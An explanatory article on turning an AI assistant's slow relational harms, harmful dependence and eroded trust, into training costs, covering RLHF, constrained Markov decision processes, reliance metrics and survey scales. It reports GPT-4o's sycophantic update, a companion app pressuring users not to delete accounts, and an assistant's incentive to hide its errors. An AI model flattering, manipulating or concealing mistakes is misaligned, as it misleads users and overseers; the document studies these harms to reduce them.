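# Measuring delayed and hidden relational harms of AI assistants as training costs

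## What a cost signal for relational harm is, and why the harm shows up late

Many people keep using AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for months. Relational harm is damage that comes from this continuing relationship rather than from any single answer. One form is harmful dependence, which is use that a person finds hard to control and that damages other parts of their life. Another is eroded trust, which is the loss of trust that the assistant deserved or that the person needs.

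Developers train an assistant to earn a high score, called the reward. A cost signal is a second number, kept separate from the reward, that penalises behaviour they want to limit. Researchers already use cost signals to reduce dangerous or offensive answers. Relational harm is harder to penalise because someone must first turn a slow change in a person's life into a number. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose using measures of long-term change in users as constraints or feedback in training. Their paper is a research agenda, and they did not train a model this way.

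### How ratings shape an assistant

Most assistants start as large language models, programs that learn to continue text. Developers then adjust them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward and changes to earn more. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human judgement.

An influential early version appeared in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Hired raters ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to fit a reward model, a function that scores a response *y* to a prompt *x*. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one response to the other. The researchers then used the reward model to train the assistant.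 In each episode, the assistant received a prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored the response, and the episode ended.

Nothing that happened to the user afterwards could affect the score. The InstructGPT team had a similar problem when they asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

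Standard RLHF is still usually a single step, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026). Prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the whole response. Developers can model several turns as a longer episode, but that departs from the standard set-up.

A rater can easily judge which of two replies is better, but finding out whether someone regretted the advice a month later takes follow-up, which platforms rarely do. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this biases training towards whatever pleases immediately.

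One public example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Trials with a small number of users looked good, though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions change over time. People noticed the flattery quickly, so the episode is weak evidence about slow harm, but it is better evidence that users' approval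 can be high while an assistant gets worse.

Safety tests often cover the same short window. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of social harms from AI, the researchers scored replies to opening messages and conversations of at most five turns. They acknowledge that this cannot capture attachment or dependence over time. Short tests are still somewhat informative, because a violation in the first reply predicted later violations when the team continued 90 of the conversations with a simulated user. It is not known whether such a violation also predicts anything about a real user three months later.

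### Delayed harm and latent harm

Ratings miss relational harm when it is delayed or latent. Delayed harm appears long after the actions that caused it. Latent harm is already present, but people can't observe it directly and have to infer it.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) give an example of delay in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study of 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They interviewed all 18 and collected four-week diaries from eight. Most participants had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One man who regularly talked to a chatbot for hours described "a little bit of withdrawal" after he cut back. He felt this only once he reduced his use, so a rater could not have found it in the earlier sessions. The study is small and has no comparison group, so it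 cannot show how common such cases are.

The clearest example of latent harm comes from psychiatry. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that two people can write similar things to a chatbot while one is agitated and rigid in a belief and the other is settled and flexible. Some of the highest-risk patients say the least, and even a perfect reading of the transcript would miss the difference. These clinicians therefore want researchers to ask users how certain they feel, how strong the urge to continue is and how they slept that night.

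Delayed and latent harms also need different remedies. A developer can record delayed harm by following users for long enough, but this does little for latent harm, which can persist for months without appearing in any record the developer keeps. Many real cases probably involve both. Morrin and colleagues describe compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people developing over days or weeks, even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe.

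### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical home for a cost signal is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions: at each step a system is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it. In the formulation that Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use, the problem is

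$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \alpha .
$$

The goal is to maximize expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below a budget. For an assistant, the symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each response in each situation. Training changes $\pi$.
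- $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, which covers the user as well as the conversation, and $a_t$ is the assistant's action. $T$ is the number of steps.
- $\tau$ is a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one user's history. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the histories that the policy produces.
- $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for an action in a state, and $c(s_t,a_t)$ is its cost.
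- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Below 1, it shrinks amounts that arrive later.
- $\alpha$ is the cost budget, the most accumulated cost the developer allows. At zero, the policy must never take an action that carries a cost. Above zero, it may incur some, as long as the average stays within the limit.

The discount factor $\gamma$ has to be chosen carefully when harm is slow, because even if a developer measures late harm perfectly, discounting can remove most of it from the total cost. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.95, a cost on day 90 counts for about 1% of its undiscounted value, since $0.95^{90}\approx 0.01$. At 0.99 it counts for about 40%.

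*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) requires the cost to be zero or more. A harmless conversation then adds nothing to the total and cannot offset harm to somebody else.

Keeping harm as a separate cost lets a developer set a limit on it and look for the most helpful behaviour within that limit. Subtracting harm from reward with a fixed weight can fail to find that behaviour, as a toy problem in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows. Let $x$ run from 0 to $\pi/2$, with $\cos x$ representing unhelpfulness and $\sin x$ representing harm. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, where harm is exactly at the limit. No fixed weight $w$ gives this solution if the developer minimises $\cos x + w\sin x$ instead. With $w$ below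 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where harm is double the limit. With $w$ above 1, it is at 0, where there is no harm but unhelpfulness is at its highest.

For convex problems, roughly those whose curves have a single valley, a correct penalty weight exists. Training a large neural network is not convex, and even where a good weight exists, finding it takes a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to hit a target for how many of a network's parameters should be zero, which a constrained method can do in one. They also object that penalties make developers less accountable. Outsiders can check a limit such as "no more than one user in a hundred", whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties may suit softer preferences, and that a model that meets a limit in training may not meet it on new data.

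*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from language models. The team asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one reward model and one cost model. Raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The team also compared a constraint, which uses a weight that adjusts during training (a Lagrange multiplier), with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high fixed weights achieved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the constraint. Over three rounds of training, harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

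Those gains concern harm that a rater can see in one answer. Dai and colleagues give their cost model a prompt and a response, and name multi-turn conversation as future work. The version of the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still defines cost on one prompt and one response. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) extends a cost constraint across several turns of customer-service dialogue, but it penalizes breaches of dialogue policy and does not try to measure what happened to the customer.

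All this work assumes that the cost function $c$ is given or that raters' labels can supply it. For relational harm we lack $c$, and the CMDP provides no way to find it. Anwar and colleagues stress that people often cannot write down real-world constraints mathematically. They use inverse constrained reinforcement learning to try to infer the constraints from the behaviour of agents that already obey them.

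The formula also assumes that the state contains everything the cost depends on, which is a demanding requirement. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a user mentions mental health difficulties ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one session, but may point to a worsening condition if the mentions are spread over ten weekly sessions. A cost function that scores each message separately gives the same total in both cases, so the state must include the user's history and the time that has passed to distinguish them.

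### Ten thousand users over ninety days

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant for 90 days. By the end, 200 have become harmfully dependent on it, 300 others have come to trust it less than it deserves, and the remaining 9,500 have suffered neither harm.

If a developer could see all this, the cost would be easy to compute. Counting each harmed user as one unit, without discounting, gives an average cost of 500 / 10,000, or 0.05 per user. To meet a budget of 0.03, the developer would have to reduce the number of cases to 300, but could do so by preventing all 200 cases of dependence and doing nothing for the 300 people who lost trust. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, and separate budgets for dependence and eroded trust would be safer here than a single one. The current levels are 0.02 for dependence and 0.03 for eroded trust.

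Now suppose the developer sees only single conversations. If each person has one a day, there are 900,000 conversations, 45,000 of them with the 500 harmed users. Assume that raters mark one in a hundred of those 45,000 as harmful, which gives 450 marks, and wrongly mark one in a thousand of the other 855,000, which adds 855. The average cost is then about 0.0015 per conversation, and nearly two thirds of the 1,305 marks are on conversations with users who were not harmed. More than 99.8% of conversations would look harmless to the developer, even though one user in twenty is worse off.

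Sampling weakens the signal further. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 training prompts. A sample of 33,000 conversations from this population would include about three per user and only 16 or 17 of the 450 correct marks. If raters judge each conversation separately, nobody sees that three came from the same person, or that the third took place at four in the morning. The marking rates are guesses, and a better rater would find more. But raters can only mark what is in the text, so they could miss someone who stops believing a reliable assistant and asks it fewer questions.

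Getting from those 500 people to a number that training can use takes several steps. Developers first need a definition that separates dependence from sensible reliance, and eroded trust from a justified correction of excessive trust. They then have to measure the harm, by asking users and by running randomised trials that show how much of it the assistant caused, and look for earlier signs of it in usage logs, retention figures and the conversations themselves. Few users will ever have a confirmed harm label, so developers must use those few to learn a cost function that estimates harm for everyone else. They must also divide each late harm among the earlier responses that contributed to it, which means estimating things like trust that aren't recorded in logs. After that, they can train the assistant to stay within its budget, while checking for Goodhart effects, where the measure stops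 tracking the harm once the assistant is under pressure to score well on it.

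## Telling harmful dependence from appropriate reliance, and eroded trust from corrected trust

Counting harmed users requires first defining who has been harmed. A person who asks an assistant forty questions a day may be relying on it sensibly, and someone who trusts it less than last month may have learned something true about it. A training cost based only on hours of use or falls in trust would penalise the assistant in both cases.

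Researchers have fairly exact measures of reliance for practical tasks, because they can compare people's choices with the right answer. Emotional use has no right answer, so researchers mostly borrow criteria from the study of addiction, and they disagree about whether those criteria fit.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust in machines such as autopilots and ship navigation systems. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the job or acting on its advice.

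Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine and still leave it off because they are short of time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. So a developer can't conclude that someone trusts an assistant less just because they have started using it less.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's abilities, can lead people to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust means trusting the machine less than its abilities warrant, and it can lead people to reject something useful, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

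High trust is not a problem in itself. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

### Measuring appropriate reliance on tasks

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance in three steps. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The researchers count only the questions on which the first answer and the advice differ, because when they agree nobody can tell whom the person relied on. They then calculate two rates:

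$$
\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{times the person switched to correct advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the advice was right}}
$$

$$
\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{times the person kept a correct answer}}{\text{times the person was right and the advice was wrong}}
$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means the person rejects good advice (under-reliance), and a low RSR means they accept bad advice (over-reliance).

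The researchers tested the measure on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%, so they were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. For a second group, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. Their RSR was about the same, but their RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. A developer who had only asked participants how far they trusted the AI would have missed this difference in behaviour, because the two groups' average ratings were nearly identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

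How often users follow an assistant's advice is a poor guide to whether their reliance is appropriate. In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each answer a long list of yes/no questions, and each disagrees with the assistant on 100 of them. The assistant is right on 60 of these and wrong on 40. Each user follows it 60 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the assistant when it was right | 54 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
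| Followed the assistant when it was wrong | 6 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| RAIR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Correct final answers | 88 | 52 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports *switch fraction* alongside RAIR and RSR. Switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. It is 60% for both users, but Ben follows good and bad advice at the same rate, so he isn't telling them apart. He would have got 60 right by copying every answer.

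A cost signal needs a single number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies these measures to advice from language models, provides one by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Ana scores 0.90 / 0.15, or 6, and Ben scores 1. But someone who followed 6% of the correct advice and 1% of the wrong advice would also score 6, despite rejecting nearly all the correct advice, so it is safer to keep both rates.

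### Separating how often people follow advice from when they follow it

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticize the standard definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. They argue that it does not separate two problems, not knowing how often the AI is right and judging individual cases poorly. It also treats a mistake on a close call as equal to an obvious blunder. Suppose a person has only a hunch about a question and the assistant is right 95% of the time on such questions. Following the assistant is sensible, yet the definition counts it as over-reliance whenever the assistant is wrong and the hunch is right.

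They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$
\gamma=\Pr\left[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\right]
$$

Here $y^{H}$ is the person's own answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's answer and $a$ is the final choice. Guo and colleagues compare four expected scores.

- $R_{\varnothing}$ is the score from always using the AI or always using the person, whichever does better overall.
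- $R$ is the score of an ideally rational person who looks at each case and picks the better bet.
- $R^{m}(\gamma)$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The most that anyone can gain by combining the two sources is $\Delta=R-R_{\varnothing}$. The real person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$
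\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^{m}}{\Delta},\qquad
\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^{m}-B}{\Delta}
$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

Suppose that on Ana and Ben's 100 disagreements, an ideal reader could always work out who was right. Then $R$ is 1, $R_{\varnothing}$ is 0.60 and $\Delta$ is 0.40. The ideal reader would follow the assistant 60 times, as often as Ana and Ben do, so neither has any reliance loss. Ana's discrimination loss is (1 − 0.88) / 0.40, or 0.30. Ben's is 1.20, and a total loss above 1 means he did worse than he would have by copying every answer. Someone who copied every answer would have a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

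In practice $R$ is usually below 1, because some errors leave no clue. It is also hard to estimate, because when every question is a different piece of text, researchers can't see how often the AI is right on that exact question. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a penalty on how often people followed it would have missed the main problem.

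They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan, again on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal mix of the two barely beat the AI alone. Following the assistant almost every time is appropriate on tasks like that, which will become more common as models improve.

Both methods require the right answer and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Ordinary conversations rarely contain either, because people often ask an assistant when they have no answer of their own. The scores also cover only the person's current decisions, so they can't show whether Ana could still do the work without the assistant a year later.

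### Emotional use has no answer key

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. When someone tells an assistant about a bad day, there may not even be a question to answer. Without a correct answer, nobody can say which advice the person should have followed, so RAIR and RSR are undefined.

Guo's framework is more flexible because its score could in principle be the person's wellbeing a month later. But the developer would then need to know how the person would have felt if they had phoned a friend or gone to bed instead of using the assistant, and logs don't contain that information.

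The amount of use alone doesn't distinguish harmful dependence from appropriate reliance. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who use an AI by similar amounts may be enjoying it casually, getting some extra reassurance, or giving it a central role in managing their emotions. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking at flexibility instead. A bond with an AI can support a person's life, but it becomes a concern when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt it and the struggle has real consequences.

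### Criteria borrowed from addiction

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, set out the criteria that researchers most often borrow. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of behavioural addiction:

- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
- mood modification, when the person uses it to change how they feel
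- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad without it
- conflict, when it interferes with the rest of their life
- relapse, when they can't cut down

Psychiatric manuals have similar lists for video games. The DSM-5, the American manual, gives nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 gives three core features of gaming disorder: impaired control, growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing to play despite negative consequences. None of these lists sets a threshold for hours of use.

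For an AI assistant, four criteria are especially useful, and heavy use alone meets none of them.

Loss of control means trying to stop or cut down and failing. One Reddit user in Shen's study kept deleting their ChatGPT account and chats but could not quit. Someone who uses an assistant all day but can easily take a week off does not meet this criterion.

Withdrawal appears only after use stops, and even then it is ambiguous. A programmer may be irritable during an outage because a deadline is close, and a person may grieve when a company retires a chatbot they were fond of. Neither reaction on its own shows that the person is addicted.

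Displacement means that time spent with the assistant replaces things the person needs or values, such as sleep or time with friends. Two hours of use a night could replace television or the person's only phone call of the day, and the usage log would look the same in both cases.

Impaired functioning, for example at school or work, is damage that has already happened. It is the criterion closest to the harm a developer wants to prevent, but it often appears late. The assistant may not be the cause, since depression can make a person both fall behind at work and talk to a chatbot more.

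The other components are easier to confuse with enthusiasm. A person absorbed in a new project thinks about it constantly, and good emotional support is supposed to improve mood. Shen and colleagues did not find the traditional pattern of tolerance, in which people need more and more time for the same effect. More often, people opened several conversations at once or turned to the chatbot for a wider range of needs, which also happens when someone learns to use a good tool. Namvarpour and colleagues, by contrast, found all six components, including tolerance, in 318 posts about teenagers' chatbot use, as Neuroscience News reports in *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*.

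### The dispute over chatbot addiction

In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, Shen and colleagues searched Reddit forums for posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and analysed 334 in which people described their own experience. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience was the most common, in 109 entries. The symptoms that best separate addiction from enthusiasm were less common. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 63 entries (fewer than one in five of the 334), relapse in 45 and withdrawal in 38.

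The researchers sorted most entries into three types. In 125, people were absorbed in fictional roleplay, and in 86 they were attached to a chatbot as a companion. Only 13 concerned compulsive searching for information, so the study contains much less evidence about people using assistants for everyday questions. Some people struggled to stop. In 28 entries, people rated an attempt to cut down or quit, and in 15 of those they called it unhelpful.

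In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux doubt that the idea of chatbot addiction is justified, because there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or can't function. Shen and colleagues reply that the posts in their study give concrete examples of these problems. They add that experts still argue about gaming disorder, even though it is in the ICD-11. Treuer and Incze also favour an addiction framework in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), but their paper is a viewpoint that draws on early clinical observations.

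Reddit posts show that some people feel they have lost control and been harmed. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for people who described themselves as addicted. The three people who coded the posts had backgrounds in computer science, and no clinician assessed anyone. The posts also can't show that chatbots caused the problem. Among the roleplay cases, 22 entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, and some of those people had struggled with it before they found chatbots.

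The wider research is also weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of reliance, attachment and dependence, and rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan stresses that reliance, attachment and dependence are different processes, which researchers often mix. For example, one study in the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, survey measures of dependence may also confuse emotional dependence with ordinary practical use.

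Confusing harmful dependence with appropriate reliance may help explain some puzzling results. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Tech Policy Press) describes a study in which people who scored as dependent reported more depression and anxiety, yet dependence had no significant link with overall mental wellbeing. Among people who mainly used chatbots to find information, dependence was associated with better outcomes. A score that rises with both distress and successful use would be a poor signal for a training cost.

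A training cost needs only evidence of harm, so a developer doesn't have to settle whether chatbot addiction is a disorder. Someone who has lost sleep and friends and can't cut back is worse off whatever the diagnosis. But the critics are right to insist on evidence of harmful consequences, because without it training would penalize every assistant that people like.

### When heavy reliance helps

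Disability is the clearest reason to separate need from harm. A blind man might use an assistant dozens of times a day to read letters, labels and screens. He thinks about it often, would be distressed to lose it and can't easily cut down, so a careless checklist would classify him as dependent. In such cases, evaluators should ask whether the person's life has become more limited since they started using the assistant. His has become less limited, because he can do more on his own. Shen and colleagues also cite research by Choi and colleagues on autistic people who use ChatGPT in everyday life as evidence that chatbots can be supportive to talk to.

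People who have little access to care may also benefit. In five of Shen's entries, the chatbot served as a free therapist. One person said it had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help. If someone has no therapist, an hour with a chatbot takes no time away from therapy. If the chatbot leads them to a doctor, the heavy use has improved their care.

Isolation is harder to judge because relief and dependence can occur together. *Human 2.0?* describes a study of the companion app Replika in which users said that AI friends reduced loneliness but could become addictive. In a follow-up survey, people who over-relied on these apps also tended to report more wellbeing from the relationship, so a user saying that the chatbot helps does not rule out harm. One person in Shen's study had gone years without kind human contact and felt loved by a chatbot. They later deleted the app, got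 back in touch with old friends and made new ones.

According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute, De Freitas similarly thinks AI companions are unusually good at producing attachment but does not regard attachment as inherently harmful. A reasonable policy is to apply no training penalty to heavy use by an isolated person who keeps control of that use, and to check later whether their contact with other people has grown or shrunk. Exempting every lonely user would be a mistake, because loneliness was a common theme among Shen's companion cases.

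### When a fall in trust is an improvement

The same problem arises with trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's capabilities and performance. By that standard, losing trust can make a person's judgment of the system more accurate.

Suppose an assistant answers 80% of tax questions correctly, but a user expects 95%. The user then catches an error. If their expectation drops to 82%, their trust has been corrected, because the gap between expected and actual accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2. If it drops to 50%, the user underestimates the assistant by 30 points and will probably ignore a lot of good advice. If it drops to 70%, the user is closer to the truth but now too sceptical.

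A simple cost can reflect this. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are correct and $m$ the share the user expects, and define the shortfall as $s=\max(0,\,q-m)$. The cost of a change in trust is then

$$
c_{\text{trust}}=\max(0,\;s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}})
$$

The penalty is zero if a user's expectation falls from 95% to 82%, 0.10 if it falls to 70%, and 0.30 if it falls to 50%. There is also no penalty for a user who always expected 60% and still does, because they haven't lost any trust.

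Admitting an error often lowers trust, so if the cost counted every fall in trust, an assistant could reduce the cost by hiding its mistakes. Under this formula, an admission adds to the cost only if trust falls below what the assistant deserves. The assistant still has some incentive to hide errors, because a user may overreact to an honest admission, so developers would still need to reward honesty separately.

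A single value of $q$ is also too crude. Lee and See say that trust should be specific to particular functions and should change when the system changes. If a user catches the assistant inventing legal citations, it is appropriate to stop trusting its citations while still using it for grammar, but to stop trusting it on everything is to overgeneralise. During the days when GPT-4o was flattering its users, they were right to trust its praise less, but some of that trust should have returned after OpenAI withdrew the update responsible.

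Trust depends on more than accuracy. In Lee and See's account, it also depends on the system's purpose, including whether the system seems to be on the user's side. Character.AI, a roleplay and companion app, warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", which one user in Shen's study called manipulative. A fall in trust for that reason is a correction, even if the chatbot's answers are as good as before.

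### Which cases should incur a cost

The training cost for dependence should apply only when a person has lost control over their use of the assistant and that use has damaged another part of their life. Withdrawal strengthens the case but is not enough alone. This rule will miss people who neglect everything else and never try to stop. Dropping the loss-of-control requirement would catch them, but it would also penalize the assistant for many people who have made an unusual choice.

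Neither cost would apply to Ben. He relies on the assistant badly, but he has not lost control of his use or lost trust that the assistant deserves. A developer who wants to prevent poor decisions like his needs a third cost, based on RAIR and RSR.

The table uses the simple count from the 10,000-user example, in which each harmed person adds one unit. In both trust cases, the assistant is right 80% of the time.

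| Case | Reason for the score | Dependence cost | Eroded trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A housebound woman talks to an assistant for three hours a day. She can take a day off easily, sleeps well and still phones her sister. | Heavy use, but she has control and nothing else has suffered | 0 | 0 |
| A student talks to an assistant for one hour every night. He has deleted the app three times, reinstalled it each time and now misses morning classes. | Failed attempts to stop, and damage to his studies | 1 | 0 |
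| A man expected 95% of answers to be right. After finding an error he expects 80% and checks the important ones. | His trust now matches the assistant's accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| A woman expected 80% of answers to be right. After one error she expects 50% and ignores a correct warning about her medicines. | She has lost trust that the assistant deserved | 0 | 1 |

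## Measuring harm by asking users

The most direct way to measure harmful dependence is to ask users, because often only they know whether they have tried to cut down on using an assistant and failed. To turn their answers into a training cost, a developer has to choose a scale, decide when to ask, score how each person has changed, and convert those changes into an average cost per user with an error range. The hardest problem is that the people who have been harmed may be the least likely to answer.

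### Choosing a scale

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the first three scales below in a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT. The WHO-5 comes from general health research. The last scale includes questions about trust.

| Scale | What people rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, short form | Eight statements, such as "I lack companionship", from never to often | Average from 1 to 4, with the two positive statements reversed |
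| Affective dependence scale, adapted for chatbots | Five statements, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | Average from 1 to 5 |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Eleven statements on matters such as constant thoughts of the chatbot, failed attempts to cut down and lost sleep | Average from 1 to 5, or a total from 11 to 55 |
| WHO-5 wellbeing index | Five positive statements about the past two weeks, each from 0 to 5 | Total multiplied by four, from 0 to 100 |
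| Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale | How emotionally responsive a system seems, and how far they feel understood by it and trust it | Two subscales, one of them for understanding and trust |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closest to measuring harmful dependence because it covers both loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life. An average score can hide whether someone meets both conditions, so it would be safer to count a person as dependent only if they report a failed attempt to cut down and at least one kind of damage. A developer would need to check this rule against clinicians' judgements. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) identifies at least seven instruments of this kind and describes all of them as in the early stages of validation.

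Affective dependence scales usually started as questions about a romantic partner. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* replaced the partner with AI and reworded statements that still sounded romantic. Five experts gave the adapted questions an average rating of 0.96 out of 1, which is good evidence that the questions are clear and relevant but doesn't show that high scorers have been harmed.

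The loneliness and wellbeing scales don't mention AI, so people who never use an assistant can answer them too, which makes comparison possible. But the scales can't show what caused a change. A WHO-5 score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing, according to *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*.

The empathy scale measures whether users feel understood, not whether they know how often the assistant is right, so it can't distinguish eroded trust from corrected trust. To measure trust, a developer could instead ask users, "Out of 100 answers to questions like these, how many do you expect to be correct?" and compare their estimates with the assistant's measured accuracy.

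### Timing the waves and scoring the change

Ideally, a baseline is measured before the person has used the assistant. This works for loneliness, but people can't report dependence on a chatbot they haven't used, so Fang and colleagues took their dependence baseline after the first week. Any dependence that formed during that week is included in the baseline and left out of the change score.

Frequent surveys catch short-lived harm but tire people out. The WHO-5 covers the past two weeks, so weekly surveys would also count many of the same days twice. For a 90-day period, a reasonable plan would be to survey users before they start using the assistant, after a week, after a month and at the end.

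The developer then compares each person with their own baseline. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change in WHO-5 score. A single person's score is too noisy to justify a training cost every time it falls by that much. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 18 points and a reliability of 0.82, so that 18% of the variance is noise. (The hospital study reports internal consistency, one measure of reliability, of between 0.81 and 0.87.) The typical error in one score is then $18\sqrt{0.18}$, or 7.6 points, and the error in the difference between two scores is 10.8. Among 10,000 users whose wellbeing had not changed, about 1,800 (18%) would falsely appear to have fallen by 10 points or more.

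Averages over many people are more precise, but they can hide rare harm. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average problematic use score after one week was 1.20, close to the minimum of 1. If the scores of 2% of users then rose from 1.2 to 4 and nobody else's changed, the average would rise by only 0.056. It would rise by the same amount if every user's score went up very slightly.

For dependence, it is better to count new cases. Let $p_A$ be the share of the assistant's users who meet the rule at the end but did not at baseline, and $p_C$ the same share in a comparison group. The estimated cost per user and its standard error are

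$$
\hat c = p_A-p_C,\qquad
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}}
$$

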